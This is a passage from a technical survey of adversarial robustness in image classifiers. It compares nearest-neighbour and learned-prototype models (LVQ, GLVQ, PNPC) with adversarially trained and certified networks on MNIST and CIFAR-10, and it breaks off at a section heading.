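For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, this predicts that 1-NN will be fragile even though the classes are separated, unless photographs have a low intrinsic dimension or the training set is enormous. Furon often measured intrinsic dimensions above 30 for CIFAR and ImageNet images, but on network features, not pixels. Salvatore and colleagues estimated only about 10 for CIFAR-10 photographs of one class, so the strength of the prediction depends heavily on how the dimension is measured. The formula also gives the perturbation as a share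 of the distance between images, so if photographs are farther apart than digits, the same share allows a larger change.

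## Learned prototypes attacked on MNIST

Mislabelled and untypical training images make 1-NN easier to fool. Learning vector quantisation (LVQ) replaces the 6,000 or so training images of each MNIST digit with between one and a few hundred learned prototypes. Each prototype usually represents many images, so one odd image has little effect on the boundary between classes. Saralajew, Holdijk and colleagues (2019) attacked three versions of LVQ and two networks on MNIST in *Robustness of Generalized Learning Vector Quantization Models against Adversarial Attacks*. They concluded that two of the versions were on a par with the most robust networks of the time and that the third was the weakest model in the comparison.

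### How training places the prototypes

Teuvo Kohonen introduced LVQ in 1988 as a rule of thumb. For each training image, the algorithm finds the closest prototype and moves it slightly towards the image if their labels agree, or slightly away if they don't. In the 1990s, Atsushi Sato and Keiji Yamada replaced the rule of thumb with a cost that training can minimise by gradient descent. In their version, generalised LVQ (GLVQ), the cost of one training image is

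μ = (d⁺ − d⁻) / (d⁺ + d⁻)

Here d⁺ is the squared Euclidean distance from the image to the closest prototype of its own class, w⁺, and d⁻ is the squared distance to the closest prototype of any other class, w⁻. The cost lies between −1 and 1 and is negative when the classifier is right. Each gradient step changes only these two prototypes, with η as the step size:

- w⁺ moves towards the image x by η · 4d⁻/(d⁺ + d⁻)² · (x − w⁺)
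- w⁻ moves away from it by η · 4d⁺/(d⁺ + d⁻)² · (x − w⁻)

The steps continue after the image has the right label, because the cost keeps falling as w⁺ gets closer and w⁻ farther away, and this is how training enlarges the margin. If a and b are the plain distances to w⁺ and w⁻, the cost equals −(b − a)(a + b)/(a² + b²), and the margin guarantee is (b − a)/2. With a = 6 and b = 8, the cost is −0.28 and no perturbation shorter than 1 can change the label. With a = 5 and b = 9, the cost falls to −0.53 and the safe radius doubles to 2. Khan and colleagues trace the link between LVQ and margins to work by Koby Crammer and colleagues in 2002, long before anyone applied it to adversarial attacks.

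The same GLVQ cost can correspond to different safe radii. Distances of 3 and 4 also give a cost of −0.28, but a safe radius of only 0.5, since the cost depends on the margin relative to the distances rather than on its absolute size. Voráček and Hein point out that because of this rescaling, minimising the cost doesn't directly maximise robust accuracy.

### Three distances and two networks

Plain GLVQ uses the Euclidean distance between the pixel values of the image and each prototype. The matrix version (GMLVQ) first multiplies the image and the prototypes by a matrix Ω, which it learns together with the prototypes, so it can give more weight to pixels, or combinations of pixels, that help tell the digits apart. In the tangent version (GTLVQ), each prototype is a flat surface instead of a point, here with 12 dimensions, and the model uses the distance from the image to the closest point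 on that surface. A single surface can cover many variations of a digit, such as different slants.

Saralajew and colleagues trained each version once with one prototype per class and once with enough prototypes to give the model about a million parameters. This required 128 prototypes per class for the plain version, 49 for the matrix version and 10 for the tangent version. Their standard network had two convolutional and two fully connected layers. The other network was the adversarially trained network from Madry's group.

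They ran nine attacks on all 10,000 test images, using the default settings of Foolbox, a software library of attacks. Five follow gradients, among them DeepFool and BIM. The other four need only the model's output: the Boundary and Pointwise Attacks, Gaussian blur, and random black and white pixels. The budgets and how the attacks were combined were the same as in the 2018 comparison. The table gives the median adversarial distance followed by the accuracy at the budget.

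| Classifier (prototypes per class) | Clean accuracy | L2 (budget 1.5) | L-infinity (budget 0.3) | L0 (budget 12 pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 99% | 1.5 / 50% | 0.12 / 0% | 19 / 73% |
| Adversarially trained network | 99% | 1.5 / 52% | 0.38 / 93% | 4 / 1% |
| Plain GLVQ (1) | 83% | 1.5 / 49% | 0.11 / 2% | 22 / 64% |
| Plain GLVQ (128) | 95% | 2.1 / 68% | 0.19 / 5% | 32 / 79% |
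| Matrix (1) | 88% | 0.5 / 3% | 0.03 / 0% | 3 / 6% |
| Matrix (49) | 93% | 0.6 / 3% | 0.04 / 0% | 6 / 18% |
| Tangent (1) | 95% | 2.1 / 68% | 0.17 / 3% | 34 / 80% |
| Tangent (10) | 97% | 2.2 / 77% | 0.19 / 4% | 35 / 85% |

The results summarized as "on a par" vary widely by model and type of attack. The tangent models and plain GLVQ with 128 prototypes per class were clearly more robust than both networks under L2 and L0. Under L-infinity, they kept at most 5% accuracy, compared with 93% for the adversarially trained network. They also made three to five times as many mistakes on clean digits as the networks. With one prototype per class, plain GLVQ only tied with the standard network under L2, and it misclassified one clean digit in six.

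The matrix version had the smallest median distance under L2 and L-infinity, whatever the number of prototypes. Saralajew and colleagues write that it scored lowest across all attacks and all models. That is slightly too strong, because with 49 prototypes per class it did better under L0 than the adversarially trained network.

More prototypes raised the median distance in nearly every case. Part of plain GLVQ's gain in accuracy under attack came from better clean accuracy, but the share of correctly classified digits that stayed correct at an L2 budget of 1.5 also rose, from 59% with one prototype per class to 72% with 128. The matrix version gained very little under L2. Adding prototypes does not always help, since 1-NN uses all 60,000 training images as prototypes and is less robust under L2 than plain GLVQ with 1,280.

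### Were the attacks strong enough?

The 2018 and 2019 studies apparently attacked the same adversarially trained network, which allows a rough check of the 2019 results. At an L2 budget of 1.5, the network's accuracy fell to 35% in the 2018 study but only to 52% in the 2019 study. The standard network kept 8% in 2018 and 50% in 2019, but the two studies used different standard networks, and the 2019 one had trained on shifted and rotated digits. The 2019 study also left out the Carlini-Wagner attack, a slower method that uses optimisation to search for the smallest successful perturbation. Its L2 accuracy figures for the networks are therefore probably too high.

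Single attacks could be very misleading for the prototype models too. For plain GLVQ with 128 prototypes per class, an attack that takes one step along the gradient failed at every step size on more than half of the images. BIM, which takes many small steps, found perturbations with a median L2 size of 2.1.

The smallest L2 perturbation that fools plain GLVQ can be calculated exactly, by the same method as for 1-NN. In 2022, Voráček and Hein did this for a similar model that Saralajew and colleagues had trained in 2020 with 256 prototypes per class.

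| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Exact robust accuracy at L2 1.5 | At 1.58 | At 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GLVQ | 95.8% | 69.7% | 67.1% | 53.5% |
| 1-NN | 96.9% | 52.1% | 47.3% | 23.7% |

The exact 69.7% is close to the 68% measured with the 2019 attacks, and the median distance must be slightly above 2, compared with 2.1 in 2019. The two models differ, so this isn't a direct check, but it makes it unlikely that the 2019 figures were large overestimates. So the L2 lead over the two networks is real, and stronger attacks on the networks could only widen it.

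The lead over 1-NN grows with the budget, from 18 percentage points at 1.5 to 30 at 2. Learned prototypes were much more robust with about one point less clean accuracy, and they used 2,560 reference points instead of 60,000. At the small L-infinity budget of 0.1, the lead almost disappears. Voráček and Hein calculated 80.9% for plain GLVQ and certified 78.3% for 1-NN.

The L0 results are less certain because they depend on two attacks that aren't guaranteed to find the smallest number of pixels needed to change the classification, and the exact methods don't cover L0. Voráček and Hein also didn't calculate exact figures for the tangent version.

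### Why the matrix version fails

The matrix version compares images with prototypes and trains with the same loss function as the other versions, so neither property is enough for robustness. It lacks a fixed relation between its own distance and the size of a perturbation to the pixels. In a two-pixel example, the input is (0, 0), the right-class prototype is (0.3, 0) and the wrong-class prototype is (1, 0.1). The classes differ mostly in the first pixel and only slightly in the second. Suppose training learns to multiply the second pixel by 20 before measuring distances, because this pixel varies little within each class and so separates the classes reliably.

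| | Plain distance | Second pixel magnified 20 times |
|---|---|---|
| GLVQ cost of this input | −0.84 | −0.96 |
| Margin guarantee in the classifier's own distance | 0.35 | 0.97 |
| Smallest L2 perturbation that changes the label | 0.65 | 0.06 |

Training has lowered the loss and nearly tripled the margin. But an attacker now only has to raise the second pixel by about 0.06, which is a change of more than 1.2 in the learned distance. The guarantee of 0.97 still holds in that distance, but in pixel values it shrinks to 0.97/20, or about 0.05.

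Saralajew and colleagues suggest that something similar happened on MNIST. Without a constraint, the matrix version tends to collapse many directions and can stretch others strongly. This helps it generalise, but it also means that a tiny change to the image in some directions causes a large change in the learned distance. They considered a penalty that keeps the stretching even, but could not train a suitable model with it on MNIST because the calculation can become numerically unstable.

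The two models with one prototype per class are especially easy to compare because both are linear classifiers. The boundary between two prototypes is flat, as it is between two training images in 1-NN, and multiplying by Ω doesn't change that. Yet the median L2 perturbation was 1.5 for the plain model and 0.5 for the matrix one. The whole difference comes from where training put the boundaries. Saralajew, Rees and colleagues (2018) point out in *Prototype-based Neural Network Layers* that a network layer also multiplies by a matrix, then adds a bias and a non-linear step. The matrix model is therefore a very small network with prototypes on top. A deep network that feeds a prototype classifier can magnify changes in the same way.

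The geometry also explains why many of the images that fooled the plain and tangent models looked like blends of two digits. The Pointwise Attack, for example, had to add the horizontal bar of a 2 or close the ring of a 9. With plain distance, the shortest way across a boundary follows w⁻ − w⁺, the difference between two prototypes that usually resemble digits. With a learned matrix, the direction becomes ΩᵀΩ(w⁻ − w⁺), which need not look like part of any digit.

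A learned distance can preserve the margin guarantee in pixel space, as the tangent version's does. That distance leaves out differences that lie within a prototype's surface and counts all others at full size, so moving an image by r changes its distance to any prototype by at most r.

In 2020, Saralajew and colleagues argued that the matrix version should be robust if the attacker's budget is also measured in the learned distance. That is true, but such a budget rules out the small pixel changes that fool the classifier. Measuring the budget this way would make sense only if people also saw those changes as large.

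They also showed that prototypes can fail because of the training loss. Robust soft LVQ uses a softmax to turn the distances to all prototypes into class probabilities and, like a network, is trained to give the right class a high probability. With 128 prototypes per class and L-infinity distance, it was 98.3% accurate on clean digits and 0% accurate under PGD at a budget of 0.3. A GLVQ model with the same distance and number of prototypes was 96.3% accurate on clean digits and 83.6% accurate under PGD. AutoAttack later reduced the 83.6% to 81.0%, and a certificate rules out much further decline. Plain GLVQ therefore kept only 5% in 2019 because it used Euclidean distance against L-infinity attacks, and prototypes can do far better.

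### Radial basis functions

An older MNIST result uses a different kind of comparison with learned centres. It comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which argues that networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly. If a linear score has n pixels as input and weights of average size m, changing each pixel by ε can shift the score by ε × n × m. With 784 pixels and an average weight size of 0.1, changing each pixel by only 0.1 can shift the score by about 7.8.

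A radial basis function (RBF) network responds only to inputs near a learned centre. In its simplest form, the probability it gives each digit is highest at that digit's centre and falls exponentially with a weighted squared distance from it. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked such a network and two others using the fast gradient sign method with an L-infinity perturbation size of 0.25.

| Classifier | Error rate under attack | Average confidence in its mistakes |
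|---|---|---|
| Linear softmax classifier | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| RBF network | 55.4% | 1.2% |

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" called RBF networks "naturally immune" to adversarial examples, but meant only that the network had little confidence when it was wrong. A single gradient step still made it mislabel more than half of the images, and a stronger attack could easily do better. Low confidence is useful if the system is allowed to refuse to answer, but the network's average confidence on clean digits was only 60.6%, so a strict threshold would also reject many ordinary inputs. On random noise, the RBF network never gave any digit a probability above 0.5, while a maxout network did so 98% of the time.

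The one-prototype GLVQ model is a linear classifier, but in 2019 it withstood L2 and L-infinity perturbations about as well as a convolutional network. This doesn't fit very well with the explanation that linearity makes classifiers vulnerable. A linear score is fragile when its weights are large compared with the gap between the classes, and GLVQ's loss function discourages that.

Goodfellow and colleagues also tried to build deep RBF networks, but every model with enough of the quadratic response to resist attacks had a high error even on its training images. *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited* (2018) returned to these networks and added an option to reject inputs. It reports resistance to several attacks and little transfer of adversarial examples to or from convolutional networks. Low transfer is weak evidence that the RBF network would resist an attacker who targets it directly and looks for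 inputs that pass its rejection threshold.

### From features to prototypes in an associative memory

GLVQ differs from standard networks in so many ways that it is hard to tell how much the prototypes contribute. Krotov and Hopfield (2017), in *Dense Associative Memory is Robust to Adversarial Inputs*, studied a model that can change gradually from detecting features to comparing images with prototypes. It computes the overlap between an image and each of 2,000 learned patterns by multiplying them pixel by pixel and summing the products. It then raises the positive overlaps to a power n, and the results count for or against each digit.

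The power n determines how many patterns influence the classification. Suppose one pattern has an overlap of 1 and several others have 0.8. At n = 2, each of the others contributes 0.64, so two of them outweigh the best match. At n = 30, each contributes about 0.001, so it would take about 800 to outweigh it. Training with a low power produces patterns that each respond to a feature shared by several digits, whereas with a high power most patterns come to resemble a whole digit, though not a copy of any training image. Clean error barely changed, from 1.51% at n = 2 to 1.80% at n = 30, so a loss of accuracy doesn't complicate this comparison as it does the one with GLVQ.

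Krotov and Hopfield started from a test digit and followed the gradient towards the model's second choice until the two labels were equally likely. At n = 2 and n = 3, the result looked like the original digit with some speckle. At n = 30, it looked like a blend of two digits, or like the original with a faint second digit behind it.

They then took images just past the decision boundary of one model and tested the other models on them. The model with n = 30 correctly classified 97% of the images that had fooled the low-power models. Many images made for the n = 30 model, however, fooled the low-power models, which Krotov and Hopfield considered reasonable because those images contained parts of both digits.

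The 97% comes from an easy transfer test. The images had gone only one step past the boundary of a model that small changes can fool, so they were still very close to clean digits. Attacks made for the n = 30 model itself fooled it on about 99% of the test images. Krotov and Hopfield did not report the size of any perturbations, so the only evidence that they grow with n is a few example images. Following the gradient also doesn't give the shortest path to the boundary, and the extra distance could be greater at high n.

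Later work has left the question largely open. *Prototype Analysis in Hopfield Networks with Hebbian Learning* (2024) still lists the link between the power and adversarial resistance as something to investigate. *Memory as an Energy Landscape* (2026) warns that robustness in this kind of memory doesn't imply robustness in other networks that use high powers. Krotov and Hopfield had some evidence of that, since using higher powers in ordinary networks made them more resistant to attacks, but still less resistant than the associative memory.

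## Prototype classifiers with proven guarantees

Attacks alone can't prove that one classifier is more robust than another. If an attack leaves classifier A with 70% accuracy and classifier B with 50%, a better attack may still bring A down to 40%. But if A has a certified accuracy of 60%, no attack within the same perturbation budget can bring it below that, so A is more robust than B at that budget. Comparing two certified accuracies proves less, because a weak certificate can miss many images that the classifier would get right under every perturbation within the budget.

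### Certifying GLVQ almost for free

In 2020, Saralajew and colleagues certified GLVQ's robustness with the margin guarantee, which is half the difference between an image's distances to the nearest wrong-class prototype and the nearest right-class prototype. GLVQ already computes these distances when it classifies the image.

The table compares their models with three networks and gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy. GLVQ used L-infinity distance in the L-infinity columns and Euclidean distance in the L2 columns. The CAP network uses a convex adversarial polytope, a calculated region that contains every output an attacker could cause. The IBP network uses interval bound propagation, which calculates a range of possible values for each unit, layer by layer.

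| Classifier | MNIST, L-infinity 0.3 | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | MNIST, L2 1.58 | CIFAR-10, L2 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLVQ | 96.3% / 79.4% | 40.7% / 20.4% | 95.8% / 34.4% | 48.6% / 38.1% |
| Tangent GLVQ | – | – | 97.1% / 44.7% | 59.5% / 44.0% |
| CAP network | 85.1% / 56.9% | 28.7% / 21.8% | 88.1% / 44.5% | 61.2% / 52.0% |
| IBP network | 98.3% / 92.0% | 49.5% / 32.0% | – | – |
| Smoothed network | – | – | 98.9% / 69.0% | 80.5% / 65.6% |

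On MNIST, the prototype models did at least as well as the CAP network, except for plain GLVQ under L2. The IBP network did much better than GLVQ on both datasets.

The smoothed network's certificate is probabilistic, while those of the other models are deterministic. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. A larger majority implies a larger safe radius, but the program can only estimate the majority from a sample, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. Smoothing is also slow. One version needed 100,100 passes through the network and about 15 seconds to certify a single CIFAR-10 image, and GLVQ certified the whole test set in that time.

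Saralajew and colleagues also used the margin to detect attacks. If an input's margin is greater than 0.3, every image within 0.3 of it gets the same label, so an attack limited to changes of 0.3 cannot have pushed it across a boundary. Rejecting every input with a margin of 0.3 or less therefore catches all successful attacks within that limit. On MNIST, this rule also rejected about 20% of the clean digits, many of them ambiguous, such as 9s that were close to a prototype of a 4.

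For Euclidean distance, though, the margin guarantee was far too cautious. At an L2 budget of 1.58, it covered 34.4% of the test images, while Saralajew and colleagues found that GLVQ kept 67.6% accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack. The guarantee was almost useless when converted to L-infinity, covering 2.9% of the images at a budget of 0.1, compared with 81.6% accuracy under PGD.

### Tighter bounds from pairs of prototypes

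Voráček and Hein showed that nearly all of the L2 gap came from a loose certificate. They calculated the same GLVQ model's exact robust accuracy at an L2 radius of 1.58 as 67.1%, almost double the certified figure and only half a percentage point below the accuracy measured under attack.

As with 1-NN, the flat boundary between two prototypes can be much farther from the image than the margin guarantee. Suppose an image is at distance 5 from the nearest right-class prototype and 5.8 from the nearest wrong-class one, so the guarantee is 0.4, half the difference. If the prototypes are 2.4 apart, the boundary is 1.8 from the image. Handwriting details that neither prototype shares increase both distances but shrink the difference between them, which lowers the guarantee without bringing the image closer to the boundary.

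Voráček and Hein used such boundaries to compute a certificate, much as Wang, Liu and colleagues had done for 1-NN. They find the distance from the image to the farthest boundary of each wrong-class prototype's cell, then take the smallest of these distances. With 400 prototypes per digit, this involves 1.44 million pairs of right-class and wrong-class prototypes for each image. Using only the right-class prototype closest to the image reduces this to 3,600 pairs, and Voráček and Hein prove that the resulting certificate is still never worse than the margin guarantee.

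The bound is sometimes exact. If the nearest point on the decisive boundary is at least as close to the wrong-class prototype as to every right-class one, that point is a successful attack, so no larger guarantee is possible. This held for about a third of the correctly classified MNIST images under L2. For the others, Voráček and Hein solved the same kind of quadratic program as for 1-NN. Exact certification took about half a second per image.

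They also took into account that pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. Suppose an image has two pixels with values 0.5 and 0, and the attacker can cross the boundary by raising the first and lowering the second by a total of 0.4. Without the limits, the smallest attack would change each pixel by 0.2, for an L2 size of 0.28. But the second pixel can't go below 0, so the attacker has to raise the first by the full 0.4, which increases the L2 size to 0.4. This is common on MNIST.

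For a model with 4,000 prototypes, the mean guaranteed L2 distance was 0.39 with the margin guarantee, 1.86 with pairs of prototypes and 1.96 with the pixel limits as well, compared with an exact mean of 1.99. When the classifier and the attacker both used L-infinity distance, there was much less room for improvement, and the mean guarantee rose only from 0.355 to 0.362.

### Which guarantees are hard to compute

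A classifier can compare images by one distance while the attacker's perturbation is limited by another. Voráček and Hein worked out how hard it is to compute the smallest adversarial perturbation and the simpler bound from pairs for nine combinations of the two distances. "Tractable" in the table means computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

| Classifier's distance | L1 budget | L2 budget | L-infinity budget |
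|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Both NP-hard | Both NP-hard | Both tractable |
| L2 | Both tractable | Both tractable | Both tractable |
| L-infinity | Exact NP-hard, bound tractable | Exact NP-hard, bound tractable | Exact NP-hard, bound tractable |

Robustness is easier to prove for prototype classifiers that use Euclidean distance, because their decision boundaries are made of flat pieces. If the perturbation is measured in the L1 or L-infinity norm, the attacker solves a linear program instead of the quadratic program required for the L2 norm.

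For L-infinity distance, the proof turns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle known to be NP-hard, into a set of prototypes. The task in 3-SAT is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to variables satisfies every condition in a list. A typical condition is "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Each pixel represents a variable, with white for true and black for false, and each right-class prototype represents a condition. Voráček and Hein choose the prototypes so that an image must satisfy a condition to be at least as close to the wrong-class prototype as to the right-class prototype for that condition. An attack therefore exists only if the puzzle has a solution.

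L1 distance with an L-infinity budget avoids this difficulty. The attacker's best plan is to move every pixel towards its value in the wrong-class prototype, as far as the budget allows. This is the best plan against all the right-class prototypes at once, so there are no combinations to search.

The pair bound stays tractable for L-infinity distance, so it can provide useful certificates even when exact ones are too hard to compute. On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.3, the bound and AutoAttack placed the L-infinity GLVQ model's robust accuracy between 80.8% and 81.0%. Saralajew and colleagues had previously left a gap of 4.2 points between the lower and upper limits.

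### Training on the bound

The pair bound is cheap enough to use in training. Voráček and Hein call the result a provably adversarially robust nearest prototype classifier, or PNPC. Training adjusts the prototypes to maximise the average over the training images of

min(guaranteed distance, R)

R is a cap that stops training from giving a few images huge safe distances by reducing those of many others. Misclassified images also influence training, because each one gets a negative number in place of the guaranteed distance, which measures how far the image is on the wrong side of the boundary.

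Unlike the GLVQ cost, this objective has a direct meaning. When certified accuracy is plotted against perturbation size, the area under the curve up to R is the average guaranteed distance for correctly classified images. Training took a few hours on a laptop.

### Results on MNIST under L2

The next table gives certified accuracy at three L2 budgets. The figures for PNPC, GLVQ and 1-NN are exact, meaning they equal the true robust accuracy. For the networks, the column for 1.58 also gives accuracy under attack, which is an upper limit on their true robust accuracy. GloRob, LocLip and BCP obtain certificates by limiting how much the network can stretch distances, while OrthConv uses layers built to preserve distances.

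| Classifier | Clean accuracy | L2 1.5 | L2 1.58 | L2 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-NN | 96.9% | 52.1% | 47.3% | 23.7% |
| GLVQ | 95.8% | 69.7% | 67.1% | 53.5% |
| PNPC | 97.3% | 75.5% | 73.0% | 56.1% |
| GloRob | 97.0% | – | 62.8% (attack: 81.9%) | – |
| OrthConv | 98.1% | – | 61.0% (attack: 75.5%) | – |
| LocLip | 96.3% | – | 55.8% (attack: 78.2%) | – |
| BCP | 92.4% | – | 47.9% (attack: 64.7%) | – |
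| CAP | 88.1% | – | 44.5% (attack: 67.9%) | – |
| Smoothed network, less noise | 98.7% | 81.8% (probabilistic) | – | 0% (probabilistic) |
| Smoothed network, more noise | 93.7% | 62.7% (probabilistic) | – | 44.9% (probabilistic) |

PNPC had higher clean and robust accuracy than GLVQ. It also classified clean digits more accurately than 1-NN, with one-fifteenth as many reference points. At a perturbation radius of 1.58, its certified accuracy was ten percentage points higher than that of the best network with a deterministic certificate.

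PNPC is certainly more robust than two of the five networks, BCP and CAP, because attacks reduced their accuracy below 73.0%. The other three kept more than 73.0% under attack, so their true robust accuracy could be higher than PNPC's. Most of those attacks were weaker than AutoAttack, which Voráček and Hein used only on OrthConv. They trained OrthConv themselves and reported the best of 20 settings, but noted that their way of padding the digits to fit its input size was probably not ideal.

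The smoothed network with less noise had higher accuracy than PNPC on clean digits and higher certified accuracy at 1.5. Its certified accuracy of 0% at 2 probably comes from the certification method rather than a real collapse in robustness. With the common settings of 100,000 noisy copies and 99.9% confidence, the method can't certify a radius above about 1.9 at this noise level, even when the vote is unanimous. The smoothed network that Saralajew and colleagues listed had a certified accuracy of 69.0% at 1.58, lower than PNPC's, but its accuracy under attack was about 90%. PNPC therefore has the higher proven accuracy at 1.58, but some networks may well be more robust in fact.

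### Several norms at once

The prototypes of the L2 model also give exact results against L1 and L-infinity attacks. The L1 size of an attack is the sum of its changes to all pixels. Voráček and Hein compared the prototypes with MMR-Universal, a network trained for guarantees in several norms. The last column counts an image only if its label is safe under all three budgets.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | L1 1 | L2 0.3 | L-infinity 0.1 | All three |
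|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNPC | 97.3% | 96.2% | 95.6% | 85.8% | 85.8% |
| GLVQ | 95.8% | 94.2% | 93.2% | 80.9% | 80.9% |
| 1-NN | 96.9% | 95.0% | 93.6% | 78.3% | 78.3% |
| MMR-Universal, certified | 97.0% | 79.2% | 89.6% | 87.6% | 79.2% |
| MMR-Universal, upper limit | 97.0% | 93.6% | 93.8% | 87.6% | 87.6% |

Here the upper limits show that PNPC is more robust than the network under L1 and L2, and less robust under L-infinity. Under all three budgets together, PNPC has the better guarantee, but the comparison remains unsettled because the network's true figure could be anywhere from 79.2% to 87.6%.

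The L-infinity budget is the hardest of the three for the prototype models. A change of 0.1 to every pixel has an L2 size of 2.8, more than nine times the L2 budget in the table.

### L-infinity and the networks of 2026

Networks clearly outperform prototype models under L-infinity, even when the prototype models use L-infinity distance. The 2026 figures come from *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* and from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, which introduced the AD-CERT training method.

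| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.1 | Certified at 0.3 | Certified at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLVQ, L-infinity distance (2020) | 96.3% | 93.5% | 80.8% | 61.3% |
| PNPC, L-infinity distance (2022) | 94.7% | 91.2% | 78.7% | 65.6% |
| CROWN-IBP network (2020) | 98.2% | – | 93.0% | 87.4% |
| Well-tuned IBP network (2026) | 98.5% | – | 94.0% | – |
| AD-CERT network for 0.3 (2026) | 98.9% | – | 94.0% | – |
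| AD-CERT network for 0.1 (2026) | 99.3% | 98.5% | – | – |

Attacks reduced the accuracy of GLVQ to 81.0% and PNPC to 78.9% at a budget of 0.3, so the networks' certificates prove that the networks are more robust. Training on the bound helped here only at a budget of 0.4, and it lowered clean accuracy somewhat.

The certificates of IBP networks depend on how the networks are trained as well as on how the certificates are calculated. For each training image, the program computes the lowest and highest score each digit could receive under attack, then adjusts the network so that the lowest score of the right digit exceeds the highest scores of the others. AD-CERT combines this with adversarial training. It attacks the network with perturbed images and trains it to respond to each one as an adversarially trained "teacher" network responds to the clean version.

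A missing certificate isn't evidence of fragility, as the teacher's results show. At a perturbation size of 0.3, it kept 93.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, but a verifier couldn't certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. The AD-CERT network kept 94.6% under the same attack and had a certified accuracy of 94.0%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.7 points. At 0.1, the teacher kept 99.0% under attack and the AD-CERT network 98.6%.

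Certified accuracy at 0.3 has improved little for years. The IBP network that Saralajew and colleagues cited in 2020 already reached 92.0%. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* tuned several methods thoroughly, found that their results were very similar, and concluded that the methods have probably reached a performance barrier.

More robustness to changes of this size may not be desirable, since Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues found that such changes can make people read some digits differently.

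PNPC's lead in deterministic L2 certificates comes from a 2022 comparison, and these 2026 results don't affect it. Khan and colleagues still cited that lead in 2026 without naming a better network, though they were not surveying L2 certificates on MNIST.

### Photographs and a learned distance

On CIFAR-10, prototype classifiers in pixel space are much less robust than the LocLip network. At an L2 budget of 36/255, Voráček and Hein report a robust accuracy of 41.9% for PNPC, 41.5% for GLVQ and 29.7% for 1-NN. LocLip had a certified accuracy of 60.7%, which is higher than the 49.2% that PNPC reached on clean images. Voráček and Hein attribute the prototypes' lower accuracy to Euclidean distance, which is a poor measure of similarity between photographs.

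They therefore replaced it with LPIPS, a distance designed to better match human judgements of similarity. LPIPS passes two images through AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and records the outputs of several layers. It rescales these outputs to a standard length at each position, then measures the Euclidean distance between the two sets. Each image's rescaled outputs form its embedding, and the prototypes are points in the same space. The margin guarantee still applies because it requires only that the distance obey the triangle inequality. The tighter bound from pairs also still applies.

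Only some points in this space correspond to images. The rescaling places all embeddings on a set of spheres, and AlexNet's outputs are never negative. Voráček and Hein used both facts to rule out many points that an attacker could never reach, which enlarged the certificates considerably. Finding exactly which points correspond to images is intractable, so the certificates still cover some impossible attacks and may understate the classifier's robustness.

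The comparison is with a larger network, a ResNet-50, which Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues had trained adversarially against LPIPS perturbations in 2021.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy in LPIPS | Accuracy under LPIPS attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNPC with LPIPS distance | 80.3% | 40.5% | 70.3% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 71.6% | – | 9.8% |

PNPC's certified accuracy is more than 30 points higher than the ResNet-50's accuracy under attack, so PNPC is provably more robust when LPIPS limits the attacker. The comparison favours PNPC, though, because it classifies images by the same distance that limits the attacker, while the ResNet-50 uses its own features.

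The result doesn't carry over to pixel distance. When Voráček and Hein attacked the same PNPC with limits on the pixels, its accuracy fell quickly:

| L-infinity budget | Accuracy | L2 budget | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 49% | 0.14 | 51% |
| 2/255 | 23% | 0.25 | 29% |
| 4/255 | 2% | 0.5 | 5% |
| 8/255 | 0% | 1 | 0% |

These failures are consistent with the certificates. If a shift of 8/255 changes the predicted label of a certified image, it must have moved the image's embedding farther than the certified LPIPS distance. AlexNet is a standard network with no defence, so a change that people barely notice can alter its outputs a great deal. The LPIPS distance between the two images is then large, and the perturbation falls outside the budget.

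Khan and colleagues point out that a certified distance in the embedding gives no information about robustness in the input space without a limit on how much the embedding can stretch differences between images. The learned matrix in LVQ needs the same kind of limit for a guarantee in pixel distance.

Laidlaw and colleagues reported that networks trained against LPIPS perturbations also resisted L2 and L-infinity attacks. Voráček and Hein's classifier was far more robust in LPIPS than those networks but much less robust to L2 and L-infinity attacks, so they consider it an open question whether robustness in LPIPS itself produces robustness in other distances.

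## One nearest neighbour against adversarial training on 135 tasks

Although 1-NN on raw pixels was far less robust than a certified network on CIFAR-10, Hagai and Weiss concluded in 2024 that modern adversarial training produces classifiers less robust than 1-NN on photographs as well as digits. They compared the two methods on 135 tasks, each of which involves telling two classes apart, such as dogs and frogs. The tasks cover all 45 pairs of classes in each of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

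### How TRADES trains a network

The main rival to 1-NN was TRADES, a form of adversarial training that Hongyang Zhang and colleagues published in 2019. It had taken first place among about 2,000 submissions to an adversarial vision competition in 2018. Ordinary adversarial training teaches a network to give the right label to perturbed images. TRADES instead minimises a sum of two terms:

error on the clean image + β × largest change in the output within the budget

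The first term rewards the right label on the clean image. The second compares the network's probabilities before and after the perturbation, without using the label. TRADES finds a damaging perturbation by adding a little random noise to the image and then taking several gradient steps in the direction that changes the output most.

Suppose a network gives a dog picture a 90% probability of being a dog, and a perturbation cuts this to 60%. Using the usual logarithmic measures, the clean error is 0.11 and the change in output is 0.23. With β = 3, the total is 0.78. A network that gives 80% both before and after the perturbation has a total of 0.22, so it scores better under TRADES, although it is less confident on the clean image.

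The weight β therefore controls the trade-off between clean accuracy and stability. In 2025, Wu, Song and colleagues raised β from 2 to 6 on CIFAR-10 in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. Clean accuracy fell from 95.2% to 93.1%, while accuracy under AutoAttack stayed between 70.7% and 71.3%.

### The results on pairs of classes

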